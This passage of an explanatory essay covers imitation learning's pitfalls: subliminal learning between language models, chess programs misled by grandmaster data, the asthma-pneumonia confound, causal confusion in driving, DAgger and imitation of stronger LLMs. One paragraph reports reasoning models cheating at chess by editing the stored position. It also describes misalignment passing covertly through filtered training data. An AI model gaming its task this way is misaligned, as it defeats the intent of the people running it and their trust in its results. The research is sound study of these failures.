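Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is nevertheless fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. The correction's *rank* limits how complicated it can be. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers, compared with a million when all the weights are trained. With Qwen's default prompt, the wolf preference peaked at rank 32, fell to 22 per cent at rank 256, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

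The invented model suggests one reason. If nine weights besides $a$ affected the numbers, each of the ten would rise by only 0.1, and the student would gain a tenth of the teacher's preference for wolves. When more weights can change to match the numbers, the weight that affects this preference changes less. This does not explain why very low ranks also failed.

The effect also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. The figures below are for rank 32.

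| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 50.4% |
| Qwen's default | None | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 95.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | None | 13.0% |

These results show that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but calling it an "artifact" may be too dismissive. LoRA is a common method, and a company that trains a model with its usual system prompt will often use the same prompt when it deploys the model. Nief and colleagues also found the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had, although never for dolphins or in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues got reliable results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI has not made the service's methods public, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits found in open models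 apply there.

Cloud and colleagues reported that filtered numbers could transmit misalignment as well as trivial traits such as a favourite animal. The simplest precaution is to avoid training a model on the output of a misbehaving model with the same base. Nief and colleagues cite a more precise method from Schrodi and colleagues, who compared the teacher's and student's predictions and ignored the digits on which the predictions differed. This eliminated the effect but requires access to both models. Tan and colleagues found early signs that inoculation prompting also helps, provided the developer can guess which trait to name.

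## Chess programs that copied grandmasters' moves without the reasons

A program can learn something badly wrong even from grandmasters' games, which contain very few bad moves. The best-known example comes from Garry Kasparov's *Deep Thinking*. In the early 1980s, Kasparov writes, Donald Michie and a few colleagues gave an experimental program hundreds of thousands of positions from grandmasters' games, hoping it would work out what leads to a win. At first it seemed to evaluate positions more accurately than conventional programs. But when it played a real game, it brought out its pieces, began an attack, gave up its queen for almost nothing and soon lost. Kasparov's explanation is that grandmasters nearly always win when they sacrifice their queen, so the program had learned to treat losing the queen as a route to victory.

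Michie was a British pioneer of AI who had worked with Alan Turing during the war. At the time of the story, his research included programs that learned from chess examples, mostly endgames with only a few pieces, so the story is plausible. But no account by Michie or his colleagues is easy to find, and the story rests on Kasparov, who published it more than thirty years after the event and ten years after Michie's death. Without the program, its training data or the moves of the game, nobody can check the explanation. Retellings have also added details, such as one online version in which the program immediately trades its queen for a random pawn.

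The program could evaluate test positions accurately and still play a terrible game because a test made from grandmasters' positions includes hardly any in which a player has thrown away a queen. A program can do well on such a test without learning how bad those positions are.

### Evaluation and search

Most chess programs choose a move by combining an evaluation function with a search. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a master's thesis about a chess program of the same name, gives a very simple evaluation function. It subtracts the total value of Black's pieces from that of White's, counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. If White has given up a queen for a rook and the sides are otherwise equal, the score is 5 − 9 = −4.

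A typical position has about 35 legal moves, and a typical game lasts about 80 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), so no computer can follow every possibility to the end. A program instead looks a few half-moves ahead, evaluates the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming that both players choose their best moves.

Suppose White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. If the search stops right after the capture, the score is +1 and the move looks good. But Black takes the queen on the next half-move, and the score drops to −8. Lai uses this example to explain the *horizon effect*, an error that occurs because a search has to stop somewhere. Programs reduce it by continuing to search captures until the position is quiet.

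### How NeuroChess learned

NeuroChess, the program that moved its queen to the centre too early, used the search from GNU-Chess, a free program, but learned its own evaluation function. Thrun wanted it to learn from nothing except the results of games. If White is the side learning, the target for the last position of a game is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Earlier positions have no result of their own, so their targets come from later positions:

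$$V_{\text{target}}(s_t)=\gamma\,V(s_{t+2}),\qquad \gamma=0.98$$

Here $s_t$ is the position after $t$ half-moves, and $V$ is the network's evaluation. If the network currently gives 0.50 to the position two half-moves later, the target for the present position is 0.49. Over many games, the results spread backwards from the final positions to the openings. This method is called *temporal-difference learning*.

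The factor $\gamma$ makes an early win worth more than a late one. In a game that White wins on move 67, the position after White's first move ends up with a value of $0.98^{66}$, or about 0.26. In principle chess doesn't need this factor, because the results already lie between −1 and 1, but Thrun found that learning failed completely without it.

A useless network that outputs 0 for every position also satisfies the rule everywhere except at the end of a game. Final positions are a small part of the data, so Thrun made the network learn 20 times as fast from them.

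NeuroChess learned from grandmasters' games. It used a database of 120,000 expert games to train a separate network, the chess model, to predict the board two half-moves later. This model helped NeuroChess work out which features of a position mattered. In a knight fork, for example, a knight attacks the king and queen at once, so the king has to move and the queen is lost. A program that looks only for correlations would need many forks to learn that the queen's position matters and the number of weak pawns does not. The chess model could show from a single example how changing one feature would affect the next position.

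Grandmasters' games also supplied many of the positions from which the evaluation network learned. NeuroChess took a random number of moves from an expert game, then played the rest against itself. This kept it from spending most of its time on hopeless positions that teach little. In the version that played the game printed in the paper, about 90 per cent of the training positions came from expert play.

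The best version of NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games against GNU-Chess, or about 13 per cent, when both programs searched two half-moves ahead. A version without the chess model won 239. When GNU-Chess searched four half-moves ahead and NeuroChess searched two, the best version won only 11 of 2,400. NeuroChess had learned to protect its king and trade pieces sensibly, but its openings were very poor.

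### The queen and the knight in the printed game

NeuroChess won the printed game, but it lost time by moving its queen early. Black's knights attacked the queen on moves 2 and 5, and each time NeuroChess had to use a move to get it to safety.

According to Thrun, the preference for a central queen disappeared when NeuroChess trained on more games against itself. This is probably because a program that overrates a central queen will keep putting it there in self-play, even when it is unsafe, and lose some of those games. The losses then lower the value it gives to a central queen. Grandmasters' games contain few such losses. Self-play also drastically increased training time, since NeuroChess had to search for each of its own moves.

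The knight sacrifice is closer to Kasparov's story. On move 51 NeuroChess gave check with a knight on a square that a pawn guarded, and the pawn took it. The program was searching at least three half-moves ahead, so the search included the capture, and the learned evaluation presumably rated the resulting position above the alternatives. It may have learned this from sound sacrifices in the expert games, or it may have misjudged the position for an unrelated reason. Thrun did not investigate the cause, and one sacrifice is too little evidence to decide.

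### How a losing move gets a winning record

To see how large this kind of error can be, imagine 100,000 positions in which a player could sacrifice the queen. The sacrifice is sound in 1,000 of them, where it wins 85 per cent of the time. In the other 99,000 it wins 5 per cent of the time. Experts play it in 900 of the sound positions and, by mistake, in 50 of the others.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
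|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Experts play the sacrifice | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| Expected wins for the experts | 765 | 2.5 | 767.5 |
| Expected wins if played in every position | 850 | 4,950 | 5,800 |

In the experts' games the sacrifice wins 767.5 times out of 950, or about 81 per cent. A player who made it in positions chosen at random would win about 6 per cent of the time. Both figures are averages of the same two winning rates, with different weights:

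$$\text{recorded rate}=0.85\times\frac{900}{950}+0.05\times\frac{50}{950}\approx 0.81$$

$$\text{rate at random}=0.85\times\frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000}+0.05\times\frac{99{,}000}{100{,}000}\approx 0.06$$

The difference comes from a selection effect. Experts play the sacrifice in 90 per cent of the positions where it is sound but in only about one in 2,000 of those where it is unsound, so the record contains hardly any failures. Soundness is also a confounder, because it leads experts to play the sacrifice and makes the sacrifice win. A program that cannot tell which positions are sound will treat the sacrifice as the cause of the win. If its other moves win about half the time, it will rate the sacrifice above them and give up its queen whenever it can.

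A program that only copied the experts' moves would not fail in this way. Without any information about soundness, it would learn that experts play the sacrifice in 0.95 per cent of positions. If it always chose the most common move, it would never sacrifice its queen, so it would miss every winning sacrifice. If it chose moves at random in the experts' proportions, it would make about 950 sacrifices, of which only nine or ten would be sound. The program in Kasparov's story seems to have learned which positions are associated with winning, as NeuroChess did, and such a program can rate a move that experts rarely play above the alternatives.

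Partial information about soundness can make the record more misleading. Suppose the program's test for soundness is right 95 per cent of the time. It approves 950 of the sound positions and 4,950 of the unsound ones. Among the experts' sacrifices that it approves, about 85 per cent win, so the test appears to work well. But a program that sacrificed its queen every time the test approved would win only about 18 per cent of those games. The rates differ because the experts had already rejected nearly all the positions that the test wrongly approves.

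A chess program could in principle work out whether a sacrifice is sound, because that depends only on the position on the board. But in medicine and driving, the record may not include the reason for an expert's action.

### How selective was Karpov?

*Karpov's Queen Sacrifices and AI* provides some evidence of this selectivity, but less than its main claim suggests. The text says that over 90 per cent of Anatoly Karpov's queen sacrifices were optimal, but the table marks only 13 of the 16 as optimal, which is 81 per cent. A footnote mentions another queen sacrifice, against Judit Polgár, which the study leaves out because it was unsound. Karpov resigned immediately afterwards. Including that game lowers the share to 13 of 17, or 76 per cent.

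The judgements come from Stockfish 14, a chess engine far stronger than any person. By its evaluation, two of the three suboptimal sacrifices worsened the player's position by about 1 and the third, in a game Karpov lost, by 2.1. The paper gives these figures in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, but they are probably in whole pawns, because a loss of one or two centipawns would hardly matter.

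Experts whose sacrifices are sound 76 per cent of the time are still very selective, since most ways of giving up a queen simply lose it. If 76 per cent of the experts' sacrifices in the invented example were sound, instead of 95 per cent, the recorded winning rate would be about 66 per cent, still eleven times the rate for sacrifices made at random.

The study covers only the queen sacrifices Karpov made, so it cannot show how many chances he turned down. Its sample may also have a selection effect, because people remember and republish brilliant sacrifices more often than ordinary blunders. Karpov's rook and knight sacrifices had an even better record, with 14 of 16 optimal, but the list came from a chess commentator's YouTube channel and is unlikely to be a random sample.

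### Looking ahead

A program that checks the consequences of a move is much less likely to give up its queen for nothing. Even if it evaluates positions only by counting pieces, it will reject the move once its search includes the capture of the queen. It needs no information about why grandmasters sacrifice their queens, because it examines what would happen in the current position.

Search works less well when the consequences take longer to appear. NeuroChess already looked ahead and continued through captures, for up to 11 half-moves in the printed game, but still moved its queen out too early. Its opponent didn't win the queen but gained time to develop its own pieces, a disadvantage for White that a short search may miss. A program that looked only a few half-moves ahead and counted pieces might also have rejected sound queen sacrifices, since several of Karpov's led to a long endgame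 instead of a quick checkmate.

Searching further ahead takes a lot of computation. Lai notes that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov could have examined no more than about five. They played at roughly the same strength, so Kasparov must have been much better at judging which positions to examine. A learned evaluation function is meant to give a program some of that judgement. It still matters in a program that searches deeply, because the program has to evaluate the positions where its search stops.

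Despite the selection effect, a program can learn a good evaluation function from recorded games if there are enough of them and a search catches immediate blunders. One later network, which was not given the rules of chess, learned from several million games alone to choose the better of two positions. Its developers reported that it played at grandmaster level when combined with a search.

### Adding random moves

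Another repair is to add the missing mistakes to the data. For Giraffe, Lai took 5 million positions from games between computers and made one random legal move in each before using it for training. Giraffe then played against itself for 12 moves from the new position. This method could produce about 175 million different positions.

The random moves act like a small experiment because the choice does not depend on whether a move is sound. In the invented example, if each position has 35 legal moves and one of them is the queen sacrifice, choosing at random produces the sacrifice about 2,857 times in 100,000 positions. Only about 29 of these are sound, so the sacrifice wins about 6 per cent of the time in the data, which is the correct average. The program can also compare the sound sacrifices with thousands of unsound ones and look for what distinguishes them.

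After the 12 moves, without waiting for the result of the game, Giraffe measured how its score had changed from move to move and adjusted its evaluation of the starting position to reduce those changes. Earlier changes counted for more because the starting evaluation was more likely to be responsible for them. If the score fell by 30 points after four moves, the fall counted as $0.7^4\times 30$, or about 7 points. When a random move had given away a queen for nothing, the search would usually find the loss at once, and Giraffe would learn to rate such positions as bad.

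Lai gave a different reason for the random moves. A search constantly reaches very unequal positions that good players would avoid, and a program that has never trained on them cannot evaluate them properly. This is distribution shift, and it has the same remedy as the selection effect. Falcon's designers, whose earlier program learned from 10,000 grandmasters' games, created unequal positions by treating every position as if it were White's turn.

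Training took about 72 hours on a machine with 20 processor cores. On a set of 1,500 positions that test long-term planning, Giraffe's score rose from about 6,000 to about 9,500 out of 15,000, which was comparable to the scores of leading engines at the time. With its improved search, the full program played at about the level of an International Master, the rank below grandmaster.

These results show that the method as a whole worked, but not how much the random moves contributed, because Lai compared Giraffe with other engines and not with a version trained without those moves. Giraffe also started with a simple evaluation that counted pieces, so it scored losing a queen as bad from the beginning.

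A chess program can try random moves safely in a computer game, since losing a queen does no harm. But random moves become less efficient when a good outcome requires several unusual moves in a row. With 35 legal moves at each turn, the chance of playing one particular sequence of three moves at random is less than 1 in 40,000. Self-play after the random move is therefore important, as it lets the program choose sensible moves from there.

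### Scoring every legal move

A stronger engine can directly supply the information missing from experts' games. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and had the engine Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, has about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion scores. At 50 milliseconds per move, a single processor would have needed about 24 years to calculate them.

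The score is an estimated chance of winning. Stockfish measures a player's advantage in centipawns, $c$, and a formula converts it to a percentage:

$$\text{win\%}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

In an equal position, $c=0$ and the chance of winning is 50 per cent. A player who has lost a queen for nothing is about 900 centipawns behind and has a chance of about 3.5 per cent. In ChessBench, a move that throws away the queen therefore has a low score even if no player in the 10 million games made it, while a sound sacrifice in a similar position has a high score. The scores do not depend on which moves the players chose, although the positions still come from their games.

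The researchers trained networks to predict these scores, then had them play the move with the highest predicted score, without any search. They also trained networks on two simpler kinds of label, Stockfish's score for each position as a whole and only the move that Stockfish ranked best. Training on the best move is imitation learning, with an engine as the expert. The table compares small networks of 9 million weights.

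| What the network learned to predict | Puzzles solved | Best move chosen | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of every legal move | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 |
| Score of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 |
| Only the best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 |

The last column shows how closely the network's ranking of all the legal moves agreed with Stockfish's. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The imitator chose the best move nearly as often as the network trained on position scores, but it ranked the moves much less accurately. This would be expected from training on best moves alone, because such data don't show whether a rejected move was slightly worse or disastrous.

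Scoring every move has an advantage partly because it provides more data. Each position provides about 29 scores but only one best move, and when Ruoss and colleagues gave all three kinds of network the same amount of data, most of the advantage disappeared. But they attribute much of the difference between the other two networks to the fact that the imitator learned only from expert moves. Those moves came from a chess engine, so the experiment does not directly measure what happens when a program copies people.

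The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. The researchers describe this as grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was 2299. It solved 95.4 per cent of a large set of puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for the version of Stockfish that produced its labels. Very few of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so it could not have memorised most of the answers.

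The labels were good for choosing between winning and losing moves, but they left out how quickly a checkmate would come. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, Ruoss and colleagues recorded a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether it would take three moves or five, so the labels did not favour the faster one. With several winning plans available, the network sometimes switched between them and failed to finish the game. The researchers fixed this by consulting Stockfish whenever the network's five best moves all scored above 99 per cent.

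This repair requires an expert that can judge every possible action, including those nobody has tried. Stockfish can do this for chess, but hospitals and employers have nothing comparable. A program that learns this way is also unlikely to become much better than the engine that supplies its labels. AlphaZero avoided that limit by learning entirely from games against itself.

Copying people's moves is the right method when the aim is to predict what people will do. Ruoss and colleagues cite Maia, a program trained on 12 million human games to predict the moves of players at different levels. A beginner's blunder is a correct label for Maia, and replacing it with Stockfish's move would make the data worse.

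### Language models at chess

Language models learn chess mostly by predicting the next move in written records of games, whether or not the move was good. In the comparison by Ruoss and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2023, was rated 1755 against other programs and solved 66.5 per cent of the puzzles. That is a respectable level for a club player. The researchers left out GPT-4 because the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had found that it struggled to play a full game without making an illegal move.

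OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data were all by players rated 1800 or higher. Such a filter removes many weak moves, but also many examples of how to punish them.

A model may also imitate weaker play than it is capable of. In 2024 Adam Karvonen studied a small language model trained only on records of chess games. The model played much worse when a game began with 20 random moves. A game with such an opening resembles one between beginners, so the most accurate prediction is a beginner's next move. Karvonen found a direction in the model's internal numbers that represented the players' skill. Shifting the numbers towards higher skill raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times, which showed that it could already play better.

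Models trained to reason before answering can examine some consequences of a move in words, which is a rough kind of search. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions, held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against Grok 4, which repeatedly lost its queen. The cause probably differs from the one in Kasparov's story, since a model that keeps track of the board badly can lose a queen without having learned anything about sacrifices. The tournament is more than a year old, and newer models may play much better.

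Some reasoning models have tried to win at chess by cheating. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its games against Stockfish, for example by changing the file that stored the position. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 per cent. This was reward hacking, so better chess games in the training data would probably not have prevented it.

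A model trained to imitate chess players can play better than they do. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained models on games by Lichess players rated no higher than 1000. The models played at about 1500 when they nearly always chose the move to which they gave the highest probability. Suppose 60 per cent of weak players find the right move in some position and the other 40 per cent make various mistakes. A model that always chooses the most common move will play the right one every time. Choosing this way removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but if most players make the same mistake, the model will always make it too.

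## The same error in medicine, driving and language models

A medical model has to learn from records of cases in which doctors chose the treatment, because a hospital can't try out bad decisions to see what happens the way a chess program can.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method produced rules people could read. One of these rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

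The rule was true of the data because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek treatment sooner.

Suppose 10 per cent of ordinary pneumonia patients die, while asthmatic patients die 6 per cent of the time in intensive care and 25 per cent of the time at home. A model that gives asthmatics a 6 per cent risk is correct for the patients in the record. It will also pass a test on new patients from the same hospital, because doctors send those asthmatics to intensive care too. But if the hospital uses the model to send low-risk patients home, it will send the asthmatics home and a quarter of them will die. The hospital needs to predict whether a patient would die at home (the target), but the model was trained on whether patients died after the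 usual treatment (the label).

A model trained to copy the doctors' admissions would not have made this mistake, because the doctors admitted asthmatics. But it would also have copied their unnecessary admissions, which the project was meant to reduce.

The most accurate models in the study were neural networks. On one dataset, the network gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 86 per cent of the time. The figure for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, was 77 per cent. The researchers still rejected the networks for use on patients and chose logistic regression.

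They could have corrected how a network handled asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. If doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, for instance, a network might predict that pregnancy lowered a patient's risk. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

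Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 per cent had died. They used a model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve learned from the data that gives the points a feature adds to or subtracts from the total. The $f_{ij}$ terms do the same for a few pairs of features, such as age and cancer. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10 per cent. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises that risk to 23 per cent or more. A doctor can check the model by looking at one graph per term.

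Given one patient who died and one who survived, this model ranked the one who died as the higher risk 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about two percentage points on these data, so the readable model achieved most of the same improvement.

The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s researchers had missed these two patterns because their rule-learning program produced no rules about either condition. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, suggests that the old network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern,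 which would mean the researchers were right to worry about patterns they couldn't see.

An expert can repair the readable model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph. It is probably better to do this after training, because if engineers remove asthma from the data beforehand, related features such as wheezing may take over part of its effect, as ordinary verbs can take over the effect of an applicant's sex. But deleting the term only removes asthma from the prediction, and asthmatics who are sent home are in much greater danger than other patients. The data cannot show how much greater, so a doctor has to supply the number.

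Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the original version is good for health insurers. The labels record what happened to patients under the usual treatment, which is what an insurer wants to predict.

A readable model also helps only if the reader can recognise its mistakes. Any doctor would object to the asthma rule. But the graph for age jumps at 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether retirement, doctors' attitudes to older patients or chance caused the jumps.

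### The car that waits for the brake light

The pneumonia data misled the model by leaving out the treatment, but data can also mislead a model by including too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns to brake from video of a human driver. The video shows a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the car learns to brake when the light is on. With the dashboard covered, it learns to brake for pedestrians instead and drives better.

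Some invented numbers show why training produces a rule that relies on the brake light. In 1,000 video frames, a driver brakes five times, for 20 frames each time. A rule that copies the light from the previous frame is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which happens ten times, so it is right 99 per cent of the time. A rule based on detecting pedestrians might be right 97 per cent of the time, because its estimates of their distance are sometimes wrong. Training will therefore select the first rule, which will also score better in a test on more video of the same driver. But on the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, and the car brakes only when the light is already on, so the car never starts braking.

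The driver's earlier braking is a confounder. It turns the light on and also predicts further braking, because people keep their foot on the pedal for longer than one frame.

The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues tested the same effect in five simulated tasks, including the video game Pong. They gave some imitators an extra clue during training, the expert's previous action, which in the video games appeared as a small number on the screen. Both kinds of imitator predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings almost perfectly. When they played for themselves, those without the clue approached the expert's score as the number of recordings grew, while those with it needed many more recordings or never caught up. In Pong, the imitators with the clue played worse even though their predictions were more accurate.

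De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained models to drive by imitation in the realistic streets of the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only some of the models received information about the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
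| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The imitator with more information predicted the recordings better but drove about half as far. Collision counts varied so much (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55) that this difference alone would prove little, but the imitator with more information did worse on all three measures of driving. Hiding the past from the imitator is not an ideal solution, because a driver needs it to judge speed.

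Recordings alone may not show which clues to ignore. In one task, driving a toy car up a hill, the expert's previous action gave 0.65 bits of information about the next action, while the two features that determined the next action gave 0.38 and 0.71 bits. A standard test for causes in recorded data implied that none of the three was a cause.

De Haan and colleagues therefore used experiments. They first trained one network to imitate the expert with any combination of features, by hiding a random selection of features in each training example and telling it which ones were hidden. They then looked for the combination that worked best, either by letting the network act and recording its total score, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where different combinations led to different actions. Pong had 30 features and so more than a billion combinations ($2^{30}$). To avoid trying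 them all, the researchers estimated how much each feature separately raised or lowered the score.

In the two simplest tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to identify the right features and recover most of the lost performance. Trial runs also worked completely in two of the video games and partly in the third. Asking the expert helped in the simple tasks but not in the games.

The researchers had planted the misleading clue in these tests, and they had not yet tried the repair on realistic driving. Trial runs would also be dangerous on a public road, because most combinations of features produce a bad driver. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids trial runs by assuming from the start that the misleading clue is the previous action. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023),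 instead vary the situation in which a demonstration begins. A driver could start some recordings with the brake light on and an empty road ahead, which would break the link between the light and the need to brake. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a feature the expert used, but they tested it only on two simple control tasks.

### Errors that lead to more errors

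An imitator can also fail without any misleading clue. A small steering error takes a car slightly off the expert's line, where it has fewer examples to follow and is more likely to make another error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's total cost over a task of $T$ steps, and $J(\pi)$ is the imitator's. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is how often the imitator chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert reached.

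Suppose a car makes five steering decisions a second and its error rate is 0.001. A 20-second drive has 100 steps. If errors had no effect on later steps, the car would make 0.1 errors on average. The bound allows up to $100^2\times 0.001=10$ extra errors, a hundred times as many. For a 40-second drive it allows up to 40, so doubling the length quadruples the possible number of extra errors.

The square appears because an early error can spoil every step after it. If a car stays lost after its first error, an average of about 4.9 steps are spoiled in a 100-step drive and 18.8 in a 200-step drive. These averages are below the bound but grow at nearly the same rate. In many real tasks, early errors do less damage. For example, a car that drifts a little can usually steer back.

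*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. An expert first drives while the computer records, and the imitator trains on the recording. Next, the imitator drives, and the expert states the right action for each situation it gets into. Engineers add these answers to the data, retrain the imitator on everything collected so far, and repeat the process. After a few rounds, the data include the situations that the imitator's errors lead to.

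With enough rounds, the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+\text{constant}$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any one imitator of this type could achieve over all the situations the successive imitators reached. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If $u$ is 5 and the error rate is still 0.001, the middle term is 0.5 for 100 steps and 1 for 200, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square. This improvement depends on errors being recoverable. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, even an expert can't limit the damage, and the new guarantee may be no better than the old one.

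Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game with a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A human provided the correct steering. An ordinary imitator did not improve with more recordings of the human's driving, because the laps were all similar and few showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never fell after 15 rounds.

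In *Super Mario Bros.*, the program trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied, a planning program, always jumped from further away, so the recordings contained no examples of getting free. DAgger supplied such examples, for the same reason that playing against itself stopped NeuroChess from moving its queen early. The improvement was much smaller in handwriting recognition, from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent of letters correct. An error there changes only one part of the next input, the guess at the previous letter.

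DAgger can also correct causal confusion. When a car ignores a pedestrian because the brake light is off, it creates the example it needs, in which the light is off and the expert says to brake. But it may take many such answers from the expert. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, it took hundreds in the hill-driving task and tens of thousands in a task with a hopping robot. A human expert would find that tedious, and on a real road the car would have to get into trouble before the expert could correct it.

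### Imitating a stronger language model

The expert can also be another model. A developer can fine-tune a weaker language model on a stronger one's answers, which costs far less than building a strong model. In 2023 several groups reported that open models trained this way nearly matched ChatGPT.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, many of which users had posted online. Crowd workers who didn't know which model had written which answer rated about 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

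Tests with known answers gave different results. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuned on | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Training on varied conversations did not improve the models' coding or general knowledge, and it made them worse at factual questions. Gudibande and colleagues think part of that drop came from the difference between the conversational training data and a test that requires short answers.

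The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13 per cent of the time, the imitator 81 per cent, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83 per cent. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. In one example, the imitator explained a technical method in the same confident format as ChatGPT but got it completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

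ChatGPT's answers were good because of what it had learned in pretraining, and its conversations contain very little of that knowledge. Suppose a model is trained to answer "1988" when asked which year a baseball team last won the championship. If the model partly learned the date in pretraining, the example trains it to use that information, but otherwise it mostly trains the model to name a year with confidence. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training on answers beyond a model's knowledge may encourage guessing.

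Some of the copied style was useful. The imitation models wrote less toxic text because they had learned from ChatGPT to refuse some requests. These refusals were visible in the data, unlike the traits that pass between models in subliminal learning.

### Training on written-out reasoning

Imitating stronger models later worked much better when the examples included the working as well as the answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 17,000 solutions by DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 16.7 to 56.7 per cent, or from 5 correct answers to 17. The competition has only 30 problems, but scores on four other tests also rose.

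The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Qwen model was larger and much better to begin with, already solving 85 per cent of an easier set of mathematics problems. The training data covered only mathematics and programming and came from a collection whose makers had checked it for correct answers. The 2023 study had also found that imitation worked on a narrow task. Li and colleagues got similar gains while changing fewer than 5 per cent of the model's weights, which suggests that the examples mostly taught it to use abilities it already had.

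Still, the written reasoning had a separate effect. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues took 4,618 mathematics solutions from another model and damaged them in various ways before training. The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests.

| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions with reasoning | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
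| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

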